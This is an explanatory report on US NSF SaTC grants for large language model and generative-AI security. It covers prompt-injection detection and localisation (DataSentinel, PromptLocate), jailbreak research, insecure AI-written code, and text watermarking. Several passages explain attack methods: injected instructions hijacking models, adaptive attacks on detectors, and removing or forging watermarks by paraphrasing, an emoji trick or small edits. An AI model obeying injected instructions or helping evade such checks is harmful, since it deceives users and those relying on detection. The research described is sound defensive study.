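# US National Science Foundation SaTC awards on the security of large language models and generative AI

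## How SaTC awards are made and how the programme came to invite generative AI research

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), created by Congress in 1950, is an independent federal agency that funds research and education in most fields of science and engineering. It gives grants to more than 2,000 universities, schools, businesses and other organisations, and runs no laboratories itself. It provides about a quarter of all federal support for basic research at academic institutions. According to *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, its current call for proposals on computer security, NSF receives about 55,000 proposals a year across all fields and funds about 11,000.

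SaTC is NSF's main programme for research on security and privacy. The letters stood for Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace until December 2024, when NSF renamed the programme Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace, or SaTC 2.0. It covers cryptography, hardware, networks, software, privacy and the behaviour of the people who attack, defend and use computer systems. Cliff Wang, one of its programme directors, counted more than 1,000 active awards in 2023 (*National Science Foundation SaTC program*, conference slides). Since about 2022, SaTC has funded some work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on generative AI more widely, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video.

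Some terms recur in these awards. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to make a model produce output that its safety training was meant to prevent. Prompt injection is an attack in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in AI output that lets a detector recognise it later. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to pass as real.

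### From proposal to award

NSF announces what a programme will fund in a numbered call known as a solicitation. Under the *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* solicitation, NSF 24-504, and its successor, US universities and colleges may apply, as may non-profit bodies with a direct link to research or education, such as research laboratories, museums and professional societies, but companies may not. Project leaders must hold a tenured or tenure-track post, or a full-time paid post in research or teaching, at an eligible US organisation. An engineer at OpenAI or Google therefore cannot lead a SaTC project on the company's own model. Companies can still help, because NSF accepts letters in which outside partners offer data, software or expertise, and its sample list of project personnel includes a paid consultant from a firm.

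Research proposals carried the designation CORE until SaTC 2.0 and have carried RES since; education proposals carry EDU. Before SaTC 2.0, NSF also sorted research into Small projects, of up to $600,000 over three years, and Medium projects, of up to $1.2 million over four years. Universities that work together can submit linked proposals for a collaborative award, which gives each university a separate grant, with its own number and amount, for the same project. The amount on one university's award page may therefore be only part of the project's total funding.

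Applicants have 15 pages to describe the work. They must state which threat they have in mind, and they choose keywords from a list so that NSF can find suitable reviewers. An NSF programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator, reviews the proposal and usually consults three to ten outside experts. Reviewers judge its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its benefit to society). The programme officer weighs their advice and recommends to a division director that NSF fund or decline the proposal. NSF tries to answer within six months. Only a grants officer can then commit the agency to funding the work, and researchers who spend money before that do so at their own risk.

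At first, the only public part of an award is its abstract, which describes the planned research. Researchers report to NSF every year, but their outcomes report for the general public is not due until 120 days after the grant expires. A four-year award that began in 2024 would therefore have no such report before 2028. For recent awards on language models, evidence of the findings has to come from published papers.

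### Three solicitations compared

NSF published *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (NSF 22-517) on October 22, 2021, about thirteen months before ChatGPT was released. Its paragraph on machine learning does not mention generative AI, but it was broad enough that a team could have applied to study attacks on language models. NSF asked for research on "adversarial ML threats in model training, deployment, and reuse", on ways of auditing AI components, and on privacy attacks such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

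Its replacement, NSF 24-504, was in use before the end of 2023. NSF kept the machine-learning paragraph and added a final sentence naming three interests: using generative AI to improve security, the risks that generative AI poses to security, and the security of generative AI systems themselves. A model that looks for flaws in software would fall under the first, mass-produced phishing messages under the second, and jailbreaks and prompt injection under the third. In its notes on the revision, NSF listed generative AI security as a new topic alongside open-source software, quantum computing and supply chains. The addition was one sentence under one of sixteen research topics, and it probably did more to signal interest than to change what was eligible.

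NSF opened the next solicitation, NSF 25-515, on December 6, 2024. It replaced the sixteen topics with five broad ones, including "Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence". NSF's examples for that topic are largely the same as those in the 2023 sentence: attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI "against people, information, and systems", AI that helps to predict and detect attacks, and machine learning that protects privacy. Neither the topic description nor the keyword list includes the word "generative", and the nearest keyword is "data science, ML, and AI". Applicants must take their first keyword from the list but may choose up to five others freely, so they can still label a project as language model research.

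| | NSF 22-517 | NSF 24-504 | NSF 25-515 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | October 2021 | 2023 | December 2024 |
| AI | Machine learning among the topics; no mention of generative AI | Same text, plus a sentence on generative AI | "Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence" is one of five broad topics |
| False or manipulated content | "Information Integrity", with misinformation and disinformation | "Information Integrity", with slightly different wording | "Information Ecosystems", without misinformation |
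| Mainly offensive research | Discouraged where harmful or at odds with law or ethics | Same | Out of scope |
| Research budget | Small: up to $600,000; Medium: up to $1.2 million | Same | Single class, up to $1.2 million |
| Education budget | $400,000, or $500,000 with an education researcher | Same | $500,000, or $600,000 for education research |
| Expected funding per year | $69 million | $69 million | $60 million |
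| Expected awards | 90 (15 education, 45 Small, 30 Medium) | 90, but the breakdown (15, 35, 25) adds up to 75 | 75 (15 education, 60 research) |

SaTC 2.0 also defines more clearly what falls outside the programme. NSF sends applicants to its other computing programmes if security and malice are only a small part of their project, or if they study reliability without considering a malicious or deceptive threat. A project on why language models make factual errors would belong elsewhere, but one on how an attacker might induce those errors could fit. Much of what people call AI safety involves no attacker, so SaTC is not the obvious place to look for NSF's support of it.

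### From information integrity to information ecosystems

In the older solicitations, deepfake research fitted best under "Information Integrity". There NSF asked for work on multimedia forensics and methods of detecting manipulated text, audio, images and video. It also asked for studies of who spreads false information online and why, of polarisation, and of ways to limit the damage in elections and public health. NSF had separately encouraged "novel and high impact proposals" on the integrity of information in a Dear Colleague Letter, *Inviting Proposals Related to Information Integrity*. NSF uses such letters to draw researchers' attention to a topic within an existing programme.

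In 2021, NSF wrote of the risks of "misinformation or disinformation" in particular domains. NSF 24-504 changed this phrase to "manipulated information" and added child safety to the examples, though misinformation still appeared elsewhere in the same paragraph. The topic descriptions in NSF 25-515 no longer mention misinformation, elections or polarisation. Its "Information Ecosystems" topic covers the trustworthy creation, spread, storage and provenance of data, where provenance means evidence of where content came from and how it was altered. NSF's examples include authenticity, information leakage and synthetic data. Among the government strategies behind the programme, NSF 24-504 cited a federal roadmap on information integrity research, which NSF 25-515 replaces with the national plan for AI research.

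The change has little effect on technical work on AI-made content. Watermarking and provenance fit the new topic well, and deepfake detectors can also be proposed under attackers' use of AI. The solicitation no longer explicitly invites studies of why people believe and share false stories, although "Human Aspects", another of the five topics, still includes social and behavioural research on threats to trust. NSF gave no reason for the new wording in its revision notes. The change of administration in January 2025 cannot explain it, since the solicitation had opened more than six weeks earlier.

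### What the limit on offensive research means for jailbreaks

SaTC exists to help defenders, and NSF has tightened its limits on research into attacks. In NSF 22-517 and NSF 24-504, the agency discouraged projects focused mainly on offensive techniques when the work would harm existing infrastructure or conflict with ethics, law or diplomacy. In NSF 25-515, it places projects that "focus primarily on the design, development, or use of offensive techniques" out of scope, "especially" where they may do harm. A project therefore no longer has to be harmful to be excluded.

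A proposal to study jailbreaks would now be hard to defend if its main product were a stronger jailbreak, even if the researchers tested it only on their own copy of a model. Yet NSF lists attacks on AI systems among its examples of welcome research. It also asks applicants to discuss countermeasures and prefers work that holds up against "strong, adaptive attackers", who know the defence and change their methods to get round it. Researchers have to build attacks to show that a defence meets that standard. A workable proposal would therefore use attacks to measure a weakness or test a remedy. It should also reach beyond a single product, because NSF ranks general principles above fixes for one platform.

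The wording leaves reviewers a good deal of discretion over how strictly to read "primarily". A project that spends its first year on attacks and its last two on defences could look offensive or defensive depending on how the applicant describes it.

### How much money there is

At first sight the programme shrank with SaTC 2.0, from $69 million a year and 90 awards to $60 million and 75. The averages are about $767,000 and $800,000 per award. The figures in NSF 24-504 do not fit together, however. Its breakdown gives 75 awards, and $69 million spread over 75 awards would be $920,000 each, which is more than the budget limits allow: 15 education awards at $400,000, 35 Small ones at $600,000 and 25 Medium ones at $1.2 million come to $57 million. (The higher limit for education projects with an education researcher would add at most $1.5 million.)

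The most likely explanation is that NSF reduced the breakdown for NSF 24-504 but kept the two totals from the preceding solicitation, NSF 22-517. The breakdown in NSF 22-517 does add up to 90 awards, which cost exactly $69 million at the same limits. If so, SaTC 2.0 did not actually cut the planned budget, which rose from roughly $57 million to $60 million for the same number of awards.

These are all forecasts that depend on available funds, and they cover the whole of SaTC, from cryptography to cybersecurity teaching. NSF sets no share aside for AI, which is one of five topics. In October 2026, NSF still listed NSF 25-515 as open on the federal grants site, with $60 million in expected funding and a next target date of January 25, 2027, despite a pause on education proposals and the agency's consolidation of its calls that year.

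### Telling a SaTC award from its neighbours

NSF supports research on language models through many programmes whose projects can look alike, so the quickest way to identify a SaTC project is by its title. NSF requires SaTC applicants to begin the title with the programme's name and the designation, as in "SaTC: CORE: Small:", which opens the title of NJIT's *Improving the Security of Large Language Model-Assisted Coding*. Linked proposals put "Collaborative Research:" before this, as with Penn State's *Securing LLMs against Prompt Injection Attacks*, and newer titles begin "SaTC 2.0: RES:". Sometimes the acronym comes later, as in the full title of NSF's *SAGE*, a project on secure hardware for running AI models on consumer devices. It starts with "Collaborative Research: CISE Crosscutting Small: SaTC:", where CISE is NSF's computing directorate.

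An award without the "SaTC" prefix in its title may still be a SaTC award. CAREER awards, which NSF gives to promising faculty early in their careers, follow their own naming rules, and SaTC is one of the programmes that can fund them. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, announced a CAREER award to Yizheng Chen for work on language models that write secure code. The announcement names the Division of Computer and Network Systems as the funder. Applicants sent all SaTC proposals to that division under NSF 24-504, but it also has other programmes, so its name alone doesn't show whether SaTC funded the award. The titles of EAGER awards, which are small grants for early exploratory work, are also an unreliable guide, because some include "SaTC" and some do not. Wang reported that one SaTC letter on education drew 202 two-page outlines, from which NSF invited 53 proposals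 and made 21 EAGER awards.

In such cases, the programme named in NSF's own award record is the deciding evidence, and anyone can look up the record by award number. Copies on other websites can mislead, because their "Program" line may give only a budget account code. Awards credited for papers need the same check. For example, NSF's public repository lists three award numbers for *Don't listen to me*, a study of jailbreak prompts, but not the programme behind any of them.

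Yuheng Bu, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, holds an NSF CAREER award for work on watermarks for language models. The subject would suit SaTC well, but the award belongs outside the SaTC portfolio. UC Santa Barbara's *Yuheng Bu Receives NSF CAREER Award for Research on LLM Watermarking* lists the funder as NSF's Division of Electrical, Communications and Cyber Systems, which is part of the Directorate for Engineering. That directorate took part in SaTC under NSF 24-504, according to NSF's archived copy of the solicitation, but is not among the directorates behind SaTC 2.0. The award's title also has no SaTC prefix. The award is worth $600,000 and runs to March 31, 2031, according to a copy of the record for NSF's *LLM Watermarking and Beyond*.

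Its content is still a good introduction to the problems that watermarking researchers face. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. A watermarking method slightly changes those probabilities to leave a detectable pattern in the finished text. In an interview for *Yuheng Bu seeks a better way* (Badham, 2026), Bu explained that current methods show only whether a text appears to have the watermark. Bu wants to encode several bits, enough to record the model version, the time or the user. Each extra bit doubles the number of sources that a detector can tell apart, so ten bits would distinguish 1,024. But each bit also limits the model's ability to choose natural wording, and so far Bu's group can embed "a few bits in a sentence".

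Attackers can erase a watermark by having another model paraphrase the text, or by translating it into another language and back. They can also forge one, so that hate speech appears to come from a respectable company's system. A stronger signal is harder to remove, but it may distort the text and make the pattern easier to spot and copy. Bu expects the project to provide a foundation rather than a complete solution, with guarantees that hold "in well-defined settings".

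Penn State has another NSF award on the security of language models, *Cybersecurity Training and Curriculum Design for Large Language Model Research Workforce*. Its full title includes the word "Small", but the prefix is for CyberTraining, another NSF programme, rather than SaTC.

These complications also make SaTC awards on generative AI hard to count, and no reliable total exists. NSF's page for the programme links to the projects it has funded but doesn't sort them by subject. For *Secure and trustworthy cyberspace*, Li and Chen (2024) retrieved 1,025 SaTC project records for 2015 to 2023 through NSF's search, but those cover every topic in the programme. A search of titles for "language model" or "generative AI" would miss projects that mention the subject only in their abstracts, and would count a collaborative project once for each university. The awards described in the following sections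 are therefore a selection.

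## Awards on prompt injection, jailbreaks and misuse of language models

The main SaTC award on prompt injection is *Securing LLMs against Prompt Injection Attacks*, a collaborative Medium project at Penn State and Duke University. It runs from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2029, according to Penn State. Neil Gong, an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, leads the work at Duke, according to his Duke profile. Penn State's project page does not list a leader. The most likely leader there is Jinyuan Jia, an assistant professor who completed a PhD under Gong in 2022 and still publishes on prompt injection with Gong's group.

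Neither Penn State nor Duke University gives its share of the budget on its project page. A copy of the NSF record for grant 2450935, which has the same abstract, lists up to $220,000. This grant is probably Duke's, because *WebInject*, one of the papers that credit it, lists Gong but not Jinyuan Jia as an author.

### Why language models obey injected instructions

An application built on a language model sends the model a prompt containing the developer's instruction, such as a request to summarise product reviews, and the data, in this case the reviews. The model receives both as a single string of text with nothing marking the reviews as data, so it may carry out an instruction that a reviewer has written into a review.

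The application runs the model *f* to get *f*(*s* + *x*), where *s* is the instruction, *x* is the data and + joins the two texts. The attacker controls some of *x* and changes it so that the model's output completes the attacker's task instead of the developer's.

SQL injection exploits the same weakness in older software. An attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a search box, and the database runs them. Programmers can usually prevent this by filtering commands out of the data or by keeping the two separate. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PromptLocate* that this is much harder with a language model, because ordinary language has no clear definition of an instruction. For example, one reader may take a sentence in an email as information, while another takes it as an order.

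The project aims to prevent such attacks, detect them, and trace them to their source (attribution). The researchers also plan to release their methods on an open platform with a tutorial. Gong's lecture slides, *Defenses against Prompt Injection*, divide the field in much the same way, but the third part is "localization", which means finding the injected text so that investigators can study it and the application can work with what remains.

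### The limits of prevention

The simplest preventive measures change the prompt. A developer can put markers around the data, paraphrase it, or repeat the original instruction at the end. These measures have had limited success. Developers can also train the model further on examples of attacks so that it keeps to its original task, or they can restrict what it may do. Jia and colleagues note that the extra training often makes a model less useful in general, and that attackers can still get past it. They also note that restrictions do not stop an attack that uses only permitted actions.

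*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested StruQ and SecAlign, two models that other researchers had trained to resist injection. The models' task was to recognise hate speech, and the attackers tried to make them judge the sentiment of another text instead. Liu and colleagues first used each model as its own detector. StruQ missed 99% of the attacks and SecAlign missed 95%. Of the missed attacks, only 5% on StruQ and 4% on SecAlign made the model do the attackers' task. But the models' scores on their own task fell from 0.65 to 0.45 for StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 for SecAlign. A model can therefore resist an attack and still give its user a bad answer. The test covered only one pair of tasks, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

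### Detection with a model that is easy to fool

Liu and colleagues built the detector DataSentinel on an idea Yohei Nakajima suggested on Twitter in 2022. It is a second language model, separate from the one that does the application's work. It receives an instruction to repeat a secret random string and ignore whatever follows, and then the text to be checked. The text is probably clean if the detector repeats the string; otherwise the detector has probably followed an instruction hidden in the text.

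This works best when the second model, the detector, is highly vulnerable to injection, so Liu and colleagues trained theirs to be more vulnerable than an ordinary model. They set up the training as a minimax game, in which the defender tries to minimise the greatest damage the attacker can do. In each round, a program first altered the injected text so that the detector would still repeat the secret string while the application's model followed the attacker's instructions. The researchers then retrained the detector to catch the altered texts. Three rounds were enough, and the training took about three hours on one graphics processor, at a rental cost of about $0.90.

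The researchers tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. They used nine known attacks to make 35,700 texts with an injected prompt. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of these for any combination of attack and task, and usually none. The same method without the special training missed up to 21% under one of the stronger attacks. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, missed none under that attack, but it flagged 60% to 100% of the clean texts, depending on the task.

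DataSentinel's false-alarm rate was close to zero, but the evidence for this is weaker. The detector flagged one of only 700 clean texts, which were short samples from standard research datasets. At that rate, a service that reads a million clean pages a day would raise about 1,400 false alarms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may flag harmless instructions, such as those a chatbot user adds to a document. It could also flag ordinary emails, which often ask the reader to do something.

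In a harder test, Liu and colleagues gave their simulated attackers full access to the detector and the application's model, withholding only the secret string. The attackers always tried to make the model judge the sentiment of a text they supplied. The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed when the attackers used their strongest method.

| The application's own task | Ordinary model as detector | Trained without the game | DataSentinel |
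|---|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate sentences | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Grammar correction | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Hate speech detection | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Logical inference | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Spam detection | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 39% | 27% | 4% |
| Sentiment analysis | 93% | 96% | 87% |

Most of the improvement came from the game, since training without it was sometimes worse than no training. The last row shows where the method fails. If the application already judges sentiment, an attacker can change its verdict with misleading content alone, which a detector that looks for injected instructions will not catch.

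The team that designed the defence also designed these attacks, so outside attackers may do better. Liu and colleagues list stronger adaptive attacks as future work. Their experiments used small open models, mainly Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which are far weaker than the models behind today's commercial assistants.

### Finding the injected text

A detector shows that a web page is contaminated, but not which part of it. Jia and colleagues designed PromptLocate to find the injected passage after a detector has raised the alarm. It works in three steps:

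- It cuts the text into segments wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next.
- It looks for injected instructions with a version of DataSentinel trained on fragments. It checks growing groups of segments, because an instruction split across several may look harmless in each.
- It looks for the data that the attacker supplied along with the instruction. It examines the segments that follow each instruction, and marks those that fit badly with the rest of the text.

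The group search matters because the detector missed 63% of contaminated segments when it checked them one at a time, even after the extra training.

Jia and colleagues measured the overlap between the passage PromptLocate marked and the one actually injected, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across seven known attacks, the average overlap was between 0.94 and 0.98. The best alternative, which estimates how much each segment influenced the model's answer, reached 0.78. Removing the marked text also stopped most of the attacks. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents that handle banking, travel, messages and office work, it cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o from 92% to 5% in messaging and from 65% to zero in banking.

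The researchers then tried eight attacks, each designed to defeat one of the three steps. Overlap stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. Before any text was removed, the two attacks aimed at the detector scored 0.24 and 0.14 on the attacker's task, compared with 0.50 for a standard attack not designed to evade detection. Attackers may therefore have to accept a weaker attack to avoid detection.

All these results assume that a detector has already caught the contaminated text, so PromptLocate does not help against attacks the detector misses. Removal is also imperfect, so a service must either discard every contaminated text or accept a small risk that part of an attack survives. PromptLocate takes about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics processor, which is tolerable if alarms are rare.

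### Fraudulent reviews and other misuse

To test attribution, Jia and colleagues simulated consumer fraud using 30 products from a collection of Amazon reviews. They gave each product seven genuine reviews and three malicious ones, with an injected prompt spread across the three to make an AI summary complain of poor quality. One type of attack succeeded for 30% of the products and another for 57%.

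PromptLocate's search then missed 2% of the malicious reviews under the first attack and 4% under the second, and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the genuine ones. The original DataSentinel, run on each review separately, missed 69% and 82%, respectively. A shop could use the search to find the accounts behind the reviews, though it would still have to identify who controlled them. The experiment used only one injected prompt, and a real fraudster would vary the wording.

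In this experiment, the fraudster manipulates someone else's model. Criminals can also use a model to write phishing messages, scam scripts or malware. The number of SaTC awards that address such misuse is unknown.

### Which results belong to the award

Liu and colleagues published *DataSentinel* in April 2025, six months before the Penn State and Duke project began. They credit four other NSF grants and one from the Army Research Office, and NSF's repository entry for the paper lists the same four NSF grants. Three of those four had already supported *PORE*, a paper on protecting recommender systems from poisoned data. Gong also leads an earlier SaTC project on the same subject, so a different SaTC award probably helped pay for *DataSentinel*.

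PromptLocate does credit grant 2450935, alongside the same four grants. The paper came out in October 2025, the month the project started, and had already received peer reviews, so the new award can have paid for only a small part of the work.

The same is true of *WebInject*, a study of attacks on AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. A conference had accepted it by August 2025 and later published it. It is mainly an attack paper, although the Penn State and Duke project's stated purpose is defence.

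Gong's group has since turned to protecting web agents. *WebSentinel*, a 2026 preprint listed by Duke doctoral student Xilong Wang, is about detecting and locating prompt injections aimed at these agents. It fits the project's aims, but it is unconfirmed whether the award supported it.

### Jailbreaks and the problem of measuring safety

Jia and colleagues also tested PromptLocate on jailbreaks. They took 100 jailbreak prompts of each of two types from JailbreakBench, a public test collection, and hid them in clean texts. The average overlap between the passages PromptLocate marked and the actual jailbreak prompts was 0.95 for one type and 0.96 for the other. The work comes from a confirmed SaTC award, but this test covers an unusual case. In most jailbreaks the user is the attacker and types the prompt directly, so there is no clean text to separate it from.

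Two other NSF awards address jailbreaks more directly, but SaTC funding is unconfirmed for both. The larger, award 2442716, is worth up to $508,000 and runs to July 2030. According to its NSF abstract, the researchers will combine simplified mathematical models with experiments to explain why AI systems fail, then use what they learn to design defences. They plan to train language models to correct themselves and keep to their safety rules under complicated jailbreaks. For agents made of several components, they want to find the weakest component and set rules for which sources an agent should trust, which is directly relevant to prompt injection. They will also study failures that involve no attacker, such as a model forgetting old skills when it learns new ones.

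Award 2450546 addresses the lack of a standard way to test the safety of language models. It is worth up to $100,000 and was due to end in June 2026. The NSF abstract describes interviews with experts, a workshop, a public safety challenge and a prototype platform that would bring together test data, models, attacks, defences and scoring tools. The small budget and the emphasis on consultation suggest that the award is closer to a planning grant for shared research facilities than to a typical SaTC research project.

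Published results show the need for a common standard. *EigenShield* presents a jailbreak defence and credits an NSF award whose programme is also unconfirmed. It reports cutting attack success by "up to 92.9%" compared with undefended models, and by up to 77.7% against attackers who adapt to the defence. Both figures are best cases, and they depend on which attacks the researchers chose and how vulnerable the undefended model was.

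In PromptLocate's tests, when the application's task and the attacker's task were both to judge sentiment, attacks still scored 0.06 after the researchers had removed every injected word, because the model sometimes made a mistake that matched what the attacker wanted. Even a perfect defence may therefore not bring the score to zero, and a reader comparing two papers can't allow for this unless both report the same baseline.

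Other NSF programmes support work on the same problem. The POSE programme, which helps open-source projects become self-sustaining, is funding Lehigh University to develop OpenTrustLLM, an open platform for testing the trustworthiness of language models.

### Insecure code from AI assistants

A language model can also create security problems when nobody attacks it. Programmers now use models to write a lot of code, and the models sometimes leave out a security check or make a mistake that an attacker can later exploit. Zhihao Yao and Iulian Neamtiu at NJIT have a $450,000 SaTC Small award (NSF award 2453331) to make such code safer. It runs from May 15, 2026 to April 30, 2029.

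Yao and Neamtiu plan to use program analysis and verification. Program analysis automatically examines code for particular properties, such as whether a program checks a user's permission before it opens a file. Verification proves that a property holds. The researchers want to state the required properties in what they call contexts, which guide the model, through its prompt, as it writes code. The model would make repeated attempts, with criteria meant to make each version more secure than the last. If it still could not produce secure code, another tool would reduce the failed program to the smallest example that shows the problem, so that a programmer could understand it and step in.

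The approach works only if someone specifies the right properties. A proof that a program checks permissions does not help if the flaw is a leaked password. Verification also becomes harder as programs grow, and the abstract does not state the size or kind of program the researchers have in mind. The project is about seven months old, and no results are known. Its CORE designation suggests that the researchers applied before SaTC 2.0 opened in December 2024, in which case they waited at least seventeen months to start.

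Yizheng Chen's CAREER project at Maryland has a similar goal and is worth about $573,000 over five years, according to the University of Maryland's *Chen Receives NSF CAREER Award to Improve Security of AI Coding Tools* (2025). SaTC funding is unconfirmed for this project too. NSF's *AIGIS* is a SaTC 2.0 award for tools that check whether someone has tampered with a pre-trained AI model before users build it into their own systems.

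## Awards on watermarking AI output and detecting deepfakes

The AIGIS tools would help users check where a model came from. Other NSF awards address the origin of content, for example whether a model wrote an essay or whether a politician really spoke the words in a recording. NSF has funded work on watermarks, which a company adds as its model produces output, and on detection methods that let outsiders look for signs of AI in finished content. However, other NSF programmes funded some of the best-known research on text watermarks, and SaTC's clearest contributions are on deepfakes and teaching.

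### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the "green list" scheme, which many later researchers have built on or used for comparison. It works on one token at a time:

- A program combines the previous token with a secret key and turns the result into a number that looks random.
- The number determines which tokens count as green for this one choice. They make up a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary, often half, and the rest are red.
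- The program adds a small bonus to the model's score for every green token, and the model then chooses as usual.
- Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the list for each position in a text and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model.

Someone who writes without the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. In a text of *T* tokens, chance predicts γ*T* green ones, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1 − γ)). If the detector counts *G* green tokens, it works out how many standard deviations separate that count from the prediction:

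*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

In a text of 200 words, with γ = 0.5 and each word counted as one token, 100 green words would be expected by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the text has 130 green words, *z* is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Only about one unwatermarked text in 90,000 would score that high. Short texts are much harder to judge. A text of 40 words with the same share of green words, 26 out of 40, has a *z* of only 1.9, which about one unwatermarked text in 35 would reach.

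NSF's public repository credits the paper to award 2229885, which is not a SaTC award. HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the award record, lists the award as a cooperative agreement for a research institute. The institute received $20 million, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). That is far more than SaTC allows for a research project.

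### Removing a watermark

Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) built *MarkMyWords*, a benchmark for comparing text watermarks. They tested more than 1,200 combinations of schemes and settings on book reports, short stories and fake news articles. The green list scheme did best at most settings. With Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, the detector typically needed about 60 tokens, or roughly 40 words, to recognise watermarked text. The watermark lowered writing quality by at most 1%, as rated by another language model.

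These results use a detection threshold that wrongly flags 2% of unwatermarked texts. A university that checked 1,000 honest essays at that threshold would wrongly accuse about 20 students. Requiring a higher *z* would reduce these errors, but detection would need longer texts.

The scheme did much worse on code. Programs from a Llama 3 model passed 17.5% of a set of coding tests without the watermark and 11% with it, and the detector recognised only 40% of the watermarked programs. The bonus rarely changes the choice when the model is nearly certain of the next token, as it often is in code. A bonus of δ multiplies the odds of a green token by *e*^δ. With δ = 2.5, the value Piet and colleagues used when the model sampled most freely, an even split between green and red becomes 92% green. But if the model is 99% sure of a red token, such as a closing bracket, the chance of a green one rises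 only from 1% to 11%. The watermark in code is therefore weak, and a green token in the wrong place can break the program.

To try to remove the watermarks, Piet and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to paraphrase the texts. Paraphrasing removed the two best schemes' watermarks at least 60% of the time, though the researchers had chosen settings for quick detection rather than resistance to tampering. (Their introduction gives 50% for the best scheme.) Translating the texts into Russian and back removed the watermarks less than 20% of the time at all but one setting.

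Another trick needs no second model. The user asks the model to put an emoji between every two words, then deletes the emojis. The watermarking program used each emoji to choose the green list for the next word, so without the emojis the detector rebuilds the wrong lists.

GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models available in 2026, which can probably rewrite text more thoroughly. The 60% figure shows that paraphrasing worked even with early tools, but it is a poor estimate of how often it would work today.

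NSF's repository entry for *MarkMyWords* lists award 2229876, which supports the ACTION Institute, an NSF institute for AI and cybersecurity, so this study falls outside SaTC too. In a study of AI-generated speech, whose abstract is also in the repository, researchers removed leading watermarks that developers add after generation. They did so without knowing how the watermarks worked and with little loss of sound quality.

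### Forging a watermark

A forger instead puts a company's watermark on text that the company's model did not write. *Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Anyone who has the secret key can add the watermark to any text, which makes it risky to share the key with outside checkers. An attacker without the key can collect many of the model's outputs and train another model to imitate the watermark, or change a few words in a genuine output.

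Changing a few words of watermarked text takes the least effort. Zhou and colleagues edited a watermarked passage comparing people with cats into a claim that men are more intelligent than women. The *z* score fell only from 10.9 to 10.5, well above the detector's threshold of 6. The attack works because the watermark was designed to survive small edits, so making a watermark harder to remove also makes it easier to misuse in this way.

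Bileve tries to solve the problem with a digital signature. The company signs each text with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one. In the experiments, the first 44 tokens of a text served as the message. A program computed a short digest of the message, signed it and turned the signature into 256 bits. Each of the next 256 tokens carried one bit. To place a bit, the program ranked the possible tokens and chose the highest-ranked one that a fixed rule matched to that bit.

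One added or deleted word can invalidate a signature, so Zhou and colleagues also gave the program a slight preference for tokens that match a stored random sequence, which leaves a weaker signal across the whole text. If the signature fails but the text still matches the sequence, someone has probably altered a genuine output. If the text fails both checks, it probably came from somewhere else.

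The researchers tested this by randomly deleting, adding or replacing 10% of the tokens in texts from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. The signature alone recognised none of the altered texts. Bileve recognised 99.8% of them in one dataset and 99.9% in the other, with no false alarms. Unigram, a version of the green list scheme with a fixed list, recognised 99.2% and 99.7% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but could not show that the texts had been altered.

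Random edits are a milder test than a full paraphrase. The signature also makes the model choose worse words. One sample output includes the phrase "versing normal silence", though a model this small may write badly anyway. Everyone who checks texts needs the random sequence, so a forger could also get it and write new text to match. The signature would fail, but the checker would conclude that the company's model had written the text and someone had altered it.

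SaTC funding for *Bileve* is unconfirmed. Zhou and colleagues credit six NSF grants, but NSF's repository entry for the paper lists only one, 2326598. That number directly follows another of the six, which suggests a collaborative award. Two of the paper's authors, Xiaolin Xu and Shaolei Ren, won a $600,000 NSF grant in 2023 to protect brain-inspired computing on small devices, according to Northeastern University's *Xiaolin Xu*. This is probably grant 2326598. The amount matches the limit for a SaTC Small project, but that does not prove which programme paid, and the grant's stated subject is not watermarking.

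### Detecting AI text without a watermark

Watermarks work only if whoever runs the model adds them, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave them out. Piet and colleagues describe two alternatives. A company can keep a copy of everything its model writes and let others search it, or researchers can train a classifier to tell AI writing from human writing, but they have to update it whenever the models change.

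Classifiers are also easy to mislead. In a study whose abstract is in NSF's repository, researchers used a second language model to attack several detectors. They had it either replace words in the first model's text with synonyms or find an instruction that changed the first model's writing style. Both attacks seriously weakened every detector in the study.

Prompt injection, normally a threat, can help detect AI-written peer reviews. Researchers hid an instruction in a paper's PDF that told any language model reading it to put a secret watermark in its review, which an editor could then check for. According to the abstract in NSF's repository, the method had high success rates with various models and withstood common countermeasures. It would not catch a reviewer who used a model without giving it the PDF. SaTC funding is unconfirmed for both studies.

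### A SaTC curriculum on watermarking

Penn State's *A Lab-based Curriculum for Watermarking AI-Generated Content* is a SaTC education award for teaching watermarking. It runs from August 15, 2024 to July 31, 2027. Google, OpenAI, Stability AI and Microsoft had already started using watermarks, but the project's abstract describes an "education gap" among students, workers and policymakers.

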